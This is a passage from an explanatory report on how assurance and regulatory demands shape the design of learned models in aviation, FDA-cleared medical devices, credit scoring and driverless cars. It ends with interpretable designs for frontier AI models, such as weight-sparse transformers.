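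Learned components have spread faster in aircraft outside civil certification, where developers need less formal evidence. In 2023, the US military's research agency, DARPA, let machine-learning software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Safety pilots were on board the X-62A to take over if necessary. Skydio, an American drone maker, has used neural networks for onboard vision in its drones since at least 2019, and small drones in the United States generally need no airworthiness certificate. These examples show that learned components can do useful work in flight, but the comparison with certified aircraft is imperfect because dogfighting requires different abilities from carrying cargo, and a small drone has little room for radar.

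The most direct evidence that assurance requirements change designs comes from the 2024 issue of EASA's concept paper, in which EASA wrote that meeting aviation's high safety standards "pushes certain applicants towards a renewed set of knowledge-based AI approaches". Knowledge-based AI, also called symbolic AI, uses rules that reviewers can check against requirements. As the regulator, EASA sees proposals that never become products, so it can observe design changes that a list of certified aircraft would not show. It gave no figures, and it reported in the same passage that learned systems still made up most of the applications and use cases it received from industry, so most of these firms were apparently still willing to try to produce the evidence.

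## How have medical and lending rules changed the models that are used?

Medical and lending regulators accept learned models far more readily than aviation authorities do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and American lenders use machine learning to help decide who gets credit. The FDA mostly looks at how well a device performs and then limits how it can change. Lenders have to tell refused applicants why, so they need to know how the model reached its result. This requirement influences the form of the model much more than the FDA's conditions do.

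### Why do medical models stay frozen?

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A maker that wants to change it later generally has to make another submission. For example, the maker of a program that marks possible tumours on lung scans could retrain it every month as new scans arrive, but might then need twelve submissions a year. Most makers instead freeze the model after training and sell that version.

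Freezing a model does not make it simpler. Most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk products, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already on sale. A neural network can pass even if nobody can explain how it reaches each answer.

In 2022, Congress allowed makers to update devices without a new submission by using a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes later. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the FDA's guidance, stress that the maker must implement the changes exactly as the plan specifies.

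For the lung program, a plan might let the maker retrain it on images from two new types of scanner. The maker could promise to test each new version on 2,000 scans it had never used before, and to release it only if it missed no more tumours and raised no more false alarms than the old version. The plan would not let the maker sell the program for a different disease. The maker pays for most of the argument only once, but pays for testing at every update.

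Few makers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Because the plans offer a way around the cost of new submissions, their low use may mean that this cost is not the main reason makers freeze models. It could also have other explanations. The FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024, so the makers of many of these devices had to design them without it. A plan also takes work to write, and a maker may not know in advance which changes it will want. Dabek and colleagues concluded that the barriers remain unidentified.

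### Image tools and language models

Most FDA-authorised AI devices do one narrow job. MedTech Dive, which tracks the FDA's list, reports that most are in radiology, which made up about three-quarters of earlier versions of the list. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* and found that the most common use was taking measurements from images, though its share had recently fallen.

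The list probably overstates how far image tools dominate medical AI, because some other software doesn't need authorisation. Congress has excluded certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals, provided the professional can independently review the basis for them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exclusion. A firm selling a risk score based on ten items in a patient's record may therefore avoid FDA review if it shows how each item contributed, but might not if it uses an opaque network. This gives developers a strong reason to choose a model that people can follow. Excluded products are not on the list, so it does not show how many developers have done this.

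The FDA has only just begun to clear devices built on large language models. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the agency had authorised any generative AI device by 10 June 2026. Fifteen days later, UpDoc announced clearance for what it calls the first medical software to use a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Clinicians use UpDoc's platform to set up AI agents for certain care tasks, a much narrower use than answering any medical question a patient might have.

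General-purpose chatbots answer medical questions every day without FDA clearance, because the FDA's authority depends on what a maker intends its product to do. A developer can therefore avoid the cost of medical assurance by making no medical claims, even if its model is the same as one sold for medical use.

### What must a lender explain?

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision or tell them how to obtain those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and bars lenders from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can give "length of residence" as a reason without further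 detail.

A scorecard gives points for each answer and adds them up, so the lender can easily see which answers lost the applicant the most points. This is harder with a model in which hundreds of calculations combine every input with every other.

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It withdrew this circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons because the law and the official comment remain in force. In July 2026, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reported the agency's position that using machine learning does not relieve lenders of their disclosure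 duties.

Bank supervisors also issue guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. From 2011, this guidance was SR 11-7, which called for independent experts to challenge each model. In April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous testing of complex and important models, so a bank that follows it will usually spend less on validating a scorecard than on validating a neural network.

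But the agencies say that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow the new guidance, and that it is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance does not cover generative AI. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the national bank regulator, the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use such models. The bulletin also rescinded the regulator's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

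### A constraint and the reason it yields

Lenders can use a more flexible model than a scorecard and still limit its behaviour. A common limit is a *monotonicity constraint*, under which a change in an input can move the score in only one direction. If m and m′ are two possible numbers of missed payments, and everything else about the applicant stays the same, the constraint is

risk(m) ≤ risk(m′) whenever m ≤ m′

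Suppose a lender's model adds up risk points for missed payments, card use and time in the current job, and refuses anyone with more than 50. These are invented results for missed payments:

| Missed payments | Past borrowers | Points without constraint | Points with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 250 | 35 | 33 |
| 3 | 100 | 28 | 33 |

Without the constraint, the model predicts a lower risk for three missed payments than for two, perhaps because a few of the 100 borrowers in the last row were lucky. The constraint rules this out, and the best fit it allows gives both groups their weighted average, (250 × 35 + 100 × 28) / 350 = 33.

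An applicant might have two missed payments, 12 points for card use and 6 for time in the job. The unconstrained model gives 53 points, so the lender refuses the loan. With a third missed payment, the total would be 46 and the lender would approve the loan. The constrained model gives 51 points in both cases, so the lender refuses either way.

The lender can find the reason by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, a method the CFPB accepts. Suppose those people averaged 18 points for missed payments, 20 for card use and 12 for time in the job. The applicant is 15 points worse on missed payments and better on the other two, so the notice should give "missed payments" as the reason. The constraint also guarantees that missing fewer payments never worsens an applicant's score.

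A neural network can obey the same constraint. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, describes the usual method, which is to stop any weight from being negative. The training program adjusts a free number θ and uses ln(1 + eᶿ), which is always positive, as the weight. A neuron might then compute

tanh(0.8 × missed payments + 1.5 × share of credit limit used − 1)

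The tanh function always rises with its input, so an increase in either quantity can only raise the result. Later layers also combine their inputs using positive weights and rising functions, so the final score can only rise too. The lender puts a minus sign on inputs that should lower the risk, such as income.

This evidence takes much less computing than the proofs about aircraft networks, which took hours for each set of weights. Engineers built the network so that the property holds for every possible input, even after retraining. But it is only one property, and it does not show that the score is accurate.

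Nor can a lender always identify the reason for a score when a model meets the constraint. Suppose a network adds 20 points when an applicant has both missed payments and high card use, but none for either alone. The score never moves in the wrong direction, but neither factor is clearly the principal reason for the 20 points. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) describes a design for regulated credit scoring that avoids this problem. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each input and adds up their outputs, so a lender can read off each input's contribution as it would on a scorecard.

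### What do lenders use, and what does the constraint cost?

Tan describes gradient boosting with monotonicity constraints as the de facto standard in credit modelling. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Tan gives no survey figures, and many lenders still use older methods. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), based on discussions with banks, reports that machine learning is spreading but that uncertainty about regulators' expectations, compliance and technical matters has affected adoption, especially at small and mid-sized banks. It also covers a cautious approach in which lenders use machine learning only for a second look at applications that a traditional model has declined.

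In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained boosted models with and without the constraint on five public datasets to measure how much it reduces accuracy. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Average loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
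| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |

The German result is too uncertain to distinguish from zero because the test set had only 300 cases. Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce performance on large datasets. But the largest dataset also had the fewest constrained inputs, so size may not fully explain the small loss. AUC can miss other losses. On the Polish data, the error in the predicted probabilities rose by about 13%, which would matter to a lender that uses them to set interest rates.

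The gain from using machine learning seems larger than the loss from constraining it. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) found that boosted models were up to 2% more accurate than logistic regression, the traditional method behind scorecards, on the same data. In simulations, this raised approvals by as much as 4%, or roughly two million extra credit card accounts a year. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data, but it suggests a large consumer lender can accept the constraint and keep most of the gain.

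Neural networks are less useful here. Tan tested a constrained network that summarises a borrower's history over time. It added no measurable benefit when the lender could also use a large, unrestricted set of hand-made inputs. It helped most when the lender could use only summaries that an auditor could check, but even then it recovered only about 5% of the accuracy lost to that restriction. Strict rules can therefore make a constrained network worth building when it otherwise would not be.

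It is harder to say how much the rules caused lenders to adopt the constraint. Tan traces it to the 2011 guidance and says validation teams would reject a scorecard that gave higher scores for heavier borrowing, however well it fitted the data. But the refusal rules only require accurate reasons, which a lender can give without making every input work in one direction. Since the constraint reduces predictive performance so little on large datasets, a lender might choose it anyway to avoid absurd decisions like the one in the example.

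### Do lenders need opaque models at all?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones on carefully prepared tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as income or age. In those cases, lenders would lose no accuracy by choosing a simple model.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but a list of three if-then rules based on age and criminal record was about as accurate. Longer forms are also more likely to contain an error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one.

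Rudin also argues that people can improve a model they understand. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find data errors and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. On this view, firms sell opaque models partly because few customers would pay for a model made of three rules that they could copy.

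One reply is that small differences in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Koklev cites a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues that tested 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that combinations of many models beat traditional techniques. A researcher may see FinRegLab's 2% as "little difference", but a large lender would notice it. Constrained boosting is a compromise between the two positions, since Rudin counts monotonicity as a light form of interpretability, well short of a model that people can follow completely.

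Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that reliable performance matters more in medicine than an explanation. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The FDA's approach to image tools is close to this view.

There is also evidence that seeing inside a model does not always help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This weakens the argument that an interpretable model is safer in use, although trained reviewers with more time might do better.

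Rudin's result may not carry over to images or language. A missed payment means the same thing on every application, so a lender can decide in advance which way it should move the score. A single pixel in a lung scan has no fixed meaning, and a brighter pixel should not always raise the estimated cancer risk. In language, a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Developers of interpretable language models therefore have to constrain the features a model learns rather than its inputs. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but argues that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

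### Can lenders add the explanation afterwards?

A lender could keep an opaque model and use a second program to work out the reasons for each refusal. If regulators accept those reasons, lenders have much less need to change the model.

Rudin objects that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model would be as good as the model itself. If the explanations were wrong for 10% of a lender's 100,000 refusals, 10,000 people would receive false reasons. An explanation can also predict a model's decisions well while naming factors the model never used. The CFPB warned in its 2022 circular that lenders had to validate these explanations, and that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

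The objection is weaker for boosted trees, because software can calculate exactly how much each input contributes under a stated rule, without training a second model to imitate the first. One popular rule, the Shapley value, introduces the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. In the example where missed payments and high card use together add 20 points, it assigns 10 to each.

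The reasons a lender gives still depend on whom it compares the applicant with, as they do with scorecards. The CFPB also accepts comparison with the average of all applicants. If that average were 9 points for missed payments, 10 for card use and 7 for time in the job, the applicant in the earlier example would be 24 points worse on missed payments and 2 points worse on card use. Card use could then appear as a second reason, although the applicant did better on it than people who only just passed. The rules therefore allow some variation in the reasons even when everyone can see how the model works.

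Regulators have neither given these explanations general approval nor banned them. FinRegLab describes lenders validating particular explanation techniques for particular uses, and the agencies' 2026 guidance lists interpretability measures as one way to assess a model. A lender can therefore legally use an opaque model, but it takes on the extra assurance cost of showing that the model's explanations are accurate, and an additive model would avoid most of that cost.

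Recent changes in guidance offer a way to test how much this cost matters. If it was holding lenders back, they should start using less constrained models within a few years of the CFPB's withdrawal of guidance in 2025 and the new model-risk guidance in 2026. It is too early to tell whether they will, but in October 2026 Tan still described constrained boosting as the standard.

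## Why do some driverless-car developers add checkable parts to end-to-end models?

Like lenders that constrain their credit models, several driverless-car developers want most of the benefit of machine learning in a system they can still partly check. An end-to-end model can learn from huge amounts of driving without anyone deciding in advance which details of a scene matter, but it gives engineers little to inspect or test separately. Waymo, NVIDIA, General Motors (GM) and Mobileye combine large learned models with parts that people can read or test. Tesla and Wayve rely more on the end-to-end model.

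### How do the systems differ?

Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model with three main parts. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). The second, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

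The parts of Waymo's model exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers that people cannot read. Engineers can therefore train the whole model together, as they would an end-to-end model. But the model also produces structured outputs, such as a list of nearby objects and a map of the lanes. To apply a rule like "stay 1.5 metres from cyclists", a checker needs the cyclists' positions, which the structured outputs can supply. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

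NVIDIA sells carmakers an end-to-end driving model that runs alongside a conventional perception and planning system, which NVIDIA describes as safety-certified. The two first appeared together in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in January 2026 that an evaluator switches control to the conventional system when confidence in the end-to-end model is low. This is close to the simplex architecture, with a fallback that can keep driving as well as stop. The CLA's system is Level 2 automation, so a person must supervise the car. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operating domain.

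GM and Mobileye both use "compound AI" to mean systems that combine several specialised components. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes GM's version. A perception decoder turns embeddings into maps and tracks of moving objects, and another part plans a path from both the embeddings and these readable outputs. Guardrails then limit the path according to physics, the space available and safety margins.

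Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a more divided design, with separate models for sensing, planning and acting. Mobileye also uses fixed safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One rule gives the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

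Here v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The rule assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at only b. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres a second, the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The car then needs a gap of about 40 metres.

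Reviewers can check this rule without knowing how the planning model works, but the software needs accurate distances and speeds to apply it. If the sensors miss a stationary lorry, the software won't detect a violation before the car hits it.

Outsiders know less about the checks in Tesla's and Wayve's software. An end-to-end network can also have readable outputs. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), two of Mobileye's leaders, inferred that Tesla's network had a second branch that outputs a model of the car's surroundings. They based this on Tesla's driver display and its purchase of 2,000 lidars, which could supply training data. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in 2025 that the network could produce such outputs and that they helped with debugging. But a readable output makes the car safer on the road only if another part, or a person, uses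 it to stop a bad manoeuvre.

For Tesla's consumer system, that is mainly the driver's job. Nissan plans to launch a driver-assistance system that uses Wayve's software in Japan in its 2027 financial year. It will pair the software with lidar to help the car avoid collisions.

| System | Readable outputs | Main check on the driving model | Does a driver supervise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Objects, lanes and other structured data | Separate, AI-based validation layer | No |
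| NVIDIA in the Mercedes CLA | Conventional perception | Conventional software running alongside | Yes |
| GM's compound AI | Object tracks and maps | Guardrails on the path | Depends on the product |
| Mobileye's compound AI | Model of the surroundings | RSS rules and overlapping systems | Depends on the product |
| Tesla's supervised system | Model of the surroundings | Driver, with attention monitoring | Yes |
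| Wayve's software in Nissan cars | Not established | Driver, with lidar to help avoid collisions | Yes |

### What reasons do the developers give?

Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (August 2026) that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". This could mean that the systems made too many dangerous mistakes, or that Waymo could not gather enough evidence that they were safe. Only the second would be an effect of assurance cost. Waymo's blog post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published alongside the interview, emphasised how hard it is to understand the decisions of a pure end-to-end system. Axios noted that, because of its head start, Waymo would benefit if regulators adopted its standards.

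GM is more explicit about assurance. Agarwal, its director of onboard autonomy, writes that developers must balance data needs and ease of inspection against how well they "can validate and certify the system". Agarwal says modular systems are easy to certify but adapt poorly to new places and rare events, while pure end-to-end systems adapt better but are hard to certify. Guardrails alone don't solve the certification problem, because engineers still can't see why the model chose a path. GM adds perception outputs that engineers can read, so they can test components and trace mistakes. Agarwal says this offers "a certifiable story and a path to higher performance".

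This is good evidence that GM considered assurance costs, but Agarwal also says the design needs less data and lets engineers improve it faster. The article promotes GM's own technology and gives no test results. GM plans to base all its products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, on one system. If evidence about shared parts carries over between products, GM can spread the cost of producing that evidence over many more sales.

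Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz focus on how much data an end-to-end model needs. They say Mobileye's customers want no more than one failure in 10 million hours for cars that let the driver look away. Public data on the version of Tesla's system available in spring 2024 showed that drivers made a critical intervention about every 10 hours.

They then imagine a far better model, which fails once in a million hours. Its remaining failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each occurring once in a billion hours. To reach the target, the developer must find and fix 900 of them. A million cars each driving an hour a day would encounter about one such situation a day at first, so Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that finding and fixing the 900 would take around three years.

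These same assumptions imply a longer wait, because the fleet encounters unfixed situations less often as the developer fixes more of them. When 200 remain, the fleet will encounter only one every five days. Adding up the expected waits gives about 2,300 days, or more than six years. The calculation also assumes that retraining fixes each situation without creating new failures. If rare failures are distributed differently, the answer could be much higher or lower.

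Some developers think that adding structure to a model can reduce the amount of data it needs. A network trained to detect every visible vehicle can learn from an unusual tractor at the roadside, while one trained only to steer may have to wait until a tractor blocks its path. Developers therefore have a reason to add readable outputs even if assurance costs nothing. However, structure can also discard useful information. For example, a list of objects may record a pedestrian's position but not that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Waymo and GM reduce this loss by also passing embeddings to the planner.

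### Is Waymo becoming more modular or less?

Waymo used to have separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, but now prefers fewer, larger ones. It calls the earlier approach "modular spaghetti" that "becomes unmaintainable at scale". Waymo would probably have kept more of the small models if its main concern had been testing parts separately. But a system with many modules has many interactions to test, so the change may have reduced some assurance costs while raising others.

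The validation layer doesn't fit the usual argument for a simple runtime checker very well either. It enforces fixed limits based on physics and traffic laws, but Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. If the learned part can only reject additional paths, its mistakes will mostly make the car too cautious. If it can also approve paths that the fixed limits would reject, Waymo needs strong evidence about the learned part too. Waymo's description is consistent with both.

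The checks may also share weaknesses with the system they check. Waymo uses the same foundation model to build its driving model, its simulator and the "Critic" that looks for bad driving. If that foundation model often mistakes a horse-drawn cart for a parked car, the driving model may pass too close, the simulator may make the cart behave unrealistically, and the Critic may not detect anything wrong. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, separate components can make the same mistake. Real driving is a more independent test, and Waymo says nothing can replace driverless miles.

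### What does Waymo's record show?

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the analysis is Waymo's own.

The record is less informative about deaths, because human drivers would have had fewer than three fatal crashes over that distance at the average US rate. The miles also cover many software versions, not just the current one. The record doesn't isolate the effect of the validation layer either, because Waymo also uses several kinds of sensor and detailed maps, and limits where and in what conditions its cars drive. To measure that effect, Waymo would have to compare its system with and without the layer, probably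 in simulation.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

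The incident shows a limit of simple checks. A path into an empty lane behind a row of cones can satisfy every rule about distance and braking. To reject that path, the checker has to recognize that the cones close the lane, which usually takes a learned model. California responded by narrowing the operating domain, which didn't require deciding whether the driving model or the validation layer was at fault.

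### Do laws require these designs?

The US government does not approve a car's driving software before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can investigate and order recalls later. States can add requirements, such as California's permits for driverless cars. None of these rules requires Waymo to produce structured outputs or use a validation layer, so it must have other reasons for adding them, though it may hope they will help it keep its permits.

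Liability may be one reason developers add checkable parts. When a car has no driver, an injured person is more likely to blame the company that built or runs it. A readable record from those parts could show that the car detected a cyclist and braked in time, although it could also show that the car failed to. Insurance is a weaker reason, because insurers can judge a large fleet by its claims without knowing how the software works. In a 2024 study with Waymo, for example, the reinsurance company Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers.

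Public trust may matter more. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. That maneuver, meant as a safe fallback, made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its technology's safety. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. Developers that saw this have good reason to spend more on assurance than the law requires.

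In Europe, by contrast, a vehicle needs type approval from a national authority before it goes on sale. Technology that does not fit the existing rules can qualify for an exemption only if the manufacturer submits test results showing that it is at least as safe as those rules require. Europe therefore offers a more direct test of whether regulators will accept an end-to-end model.

### How has Tesla sought approval in Europe?

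In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can steer, brake and accelerate while a driver watches the road. RDW said it had tested the system for more than a year and a half on tracks and public roads. It stressed that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

The end-to-end architecture of Tesla's system caused some of the legal difficulty. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explained that the approval included exemptions because current law is written for separate systems or functions and does not fully apply to one that works as a single unit. Other exemptions concerned the system's behaviour, such as letting drivers keep their hands off the wheel in more situations.

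In October 2026, a Reuters investigation of hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators found that Tesla had repeatedly pressed RDW, the Dutch regulator, to make its review less intensive. Claims Journal republished the investigation as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). According to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla objected in April 2025 to a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work and said it would not pay until it had an hour-by-hour account. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort.

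RDW also offered to watch some tests remotely instead of sending an inspector. When Tesla resisted a meeting about software updates, which can include a retrained model, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". RDW told Reuters that it routinely talked to manufacturers and that this did not make its assessment less independent or thorough.

The bill was probably a small part of Tesla's assurance cost. Building the safety argument would have cost at least €3.65 million by the National Research Council's ten-to-one rule of thumb. If 100,000 European owners would each pay €100 a month for the system, Tesla would also lose €10 million in revenue for every month without approval, about 27 times the disputed bill. In November 2024, a Tesla employee had told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our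 leadership".

Tesla also sent regulators its own safety studies. In Europe, it had only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles with the system active, all driven by professionals it employed. It compared those miles with hundreds of millions driven by ordinary owners. The sample was too small to compare crash rates, so Tesla used substitutes such as hard braking and honking. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

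RDW may have had better evidence. In Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading full self driving safety data*, RDW said it ran its own tests and did not rely on marketing claims. But Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reported in August 2026 that RDW would not disclose how it had evaluated the system or why it considered the system safe. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the evidence was about the model and how much was about the driver.

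Other countries' most public objection was that drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit it had detected by up to 50%. Sweden's transport administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed this feature, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*. Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, reported that Germany and Tesla had agreed on a limit of 10% instead. Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, but none of these changes required a different kind of driving model.

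In a document dated 27 November, the European Commission said further changes were still necessary to resolve safety concerns, according to Matta in *Tesla FSD*. The Netherlands had submitted a list of adjustments on 10 November, but the details were not public. By early December, the system was available in 12 EU countries.

Member states plan to vote on 15 December 2026. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that France would vote in favour. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would also cancel the national approvals.

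### Does a responsible driver replace evidence about the model?

Traficom calls monitoring and intervention by the driver "the system's primary means of risk management". The driver is in effect the runtime checker, so Tesla needs less evidence about its model than it would for a car with nobody at the wheel. This probably saves Tesla a lot, but it then has to show that drivers notice the model's mistakes and react in time.

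The 2024 intervention figures show how reliably drivers may have to catch the system's errors. There was one critical intervention every 10 hours, or about every 300 miles, while US drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles. If every intervention had prevented such a crash, drivers would have had to catch all but about one in 1,700 of the system's critical errors to match ordinary driving. Many of those errors would not have led to a crash, and the software has changed since. If errors became ten times rarer, drivers could miss one in 170, but they might also pay less attention because they would see fewer errors.

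Traficom therefore examined the driver's task as well as the software. Drivers whose hands are off the wheel have to grip it before they can steer, and it may be turning at the time. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres for every second they take to regain control. The system sometimes reacts faster than a person can, so drivers also have to anticipate its mistakes. Cameras can detect whether drivers are looking at the road, but not whether they understand what is about to go wrong.

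Tesla still faces some legal risk when it keeps the driver responsible. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, even though the driver had admitted being distracted.

Avoiding assurance costs may not be Tesla's main reason for keeping a driver, because a model that still makes too many mistakes needs supervision however easy it is to gather evidence about its safety. Some developers also keep other checks in supervised cars. The Mercedes CLA has a driver who is responsible for the car, but NVIDIA still runs conventional software beside its end-to-end model. NVIDIA may want to use the same design in driverless cars later, and it also sells the chips that run both sets of software.

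The December vote could affect other carmakers' choices. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, by ETSC, a road-safety group critical of the approval, explains that a yes vote would oblige the Commission to change the general rules to match the approval. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology without a special exemption. Carmakers could then sell supervised end-to-end systems in Europe at a lower assurance cost than Tesla faced, but driverless cars would still need approval under separate rules.

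## What would a modular or interpretable frontier model cost?

A car has a narrower purpose than a frontier model, and its maker can limit where it drives. Nobody can write a complete specification for a frontier model, because people use it for tasks its developer never thought of. Its operating domain also has no clear boundary, since users can type in anything and a model that controls a computer can run almost any program. The abilities customers pay for came from training one large, general network, so a developer who breaks the network up may lose them. No older system does the same work, so developers have no equivalent of the ACAS Xu tables to compare a model with or fall back on.

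In the simple model of design choice, this makes the learned design worth far more than the hand-written one. A developer would give it up only if assurance costs were enormous or another design kept most of its value. Researchers have proposed several such designs. Some would make the network itself readable, or make the model reason in readable text. Others would divide the work among narrow services, or use AI only to write conventional software.

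### Networks with most connections removed

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron connects to thousands of others and may take part in many unrelated tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers at OpenAI with most weights fixed at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

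They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the network copies the type from the opening mark.

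Reading a circuit can reveal a fault before any test does. The circuit for closing nested lists measured depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes when closing long nested lists. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Testers without the circuit would have found this fault only if they happened to try long lists.

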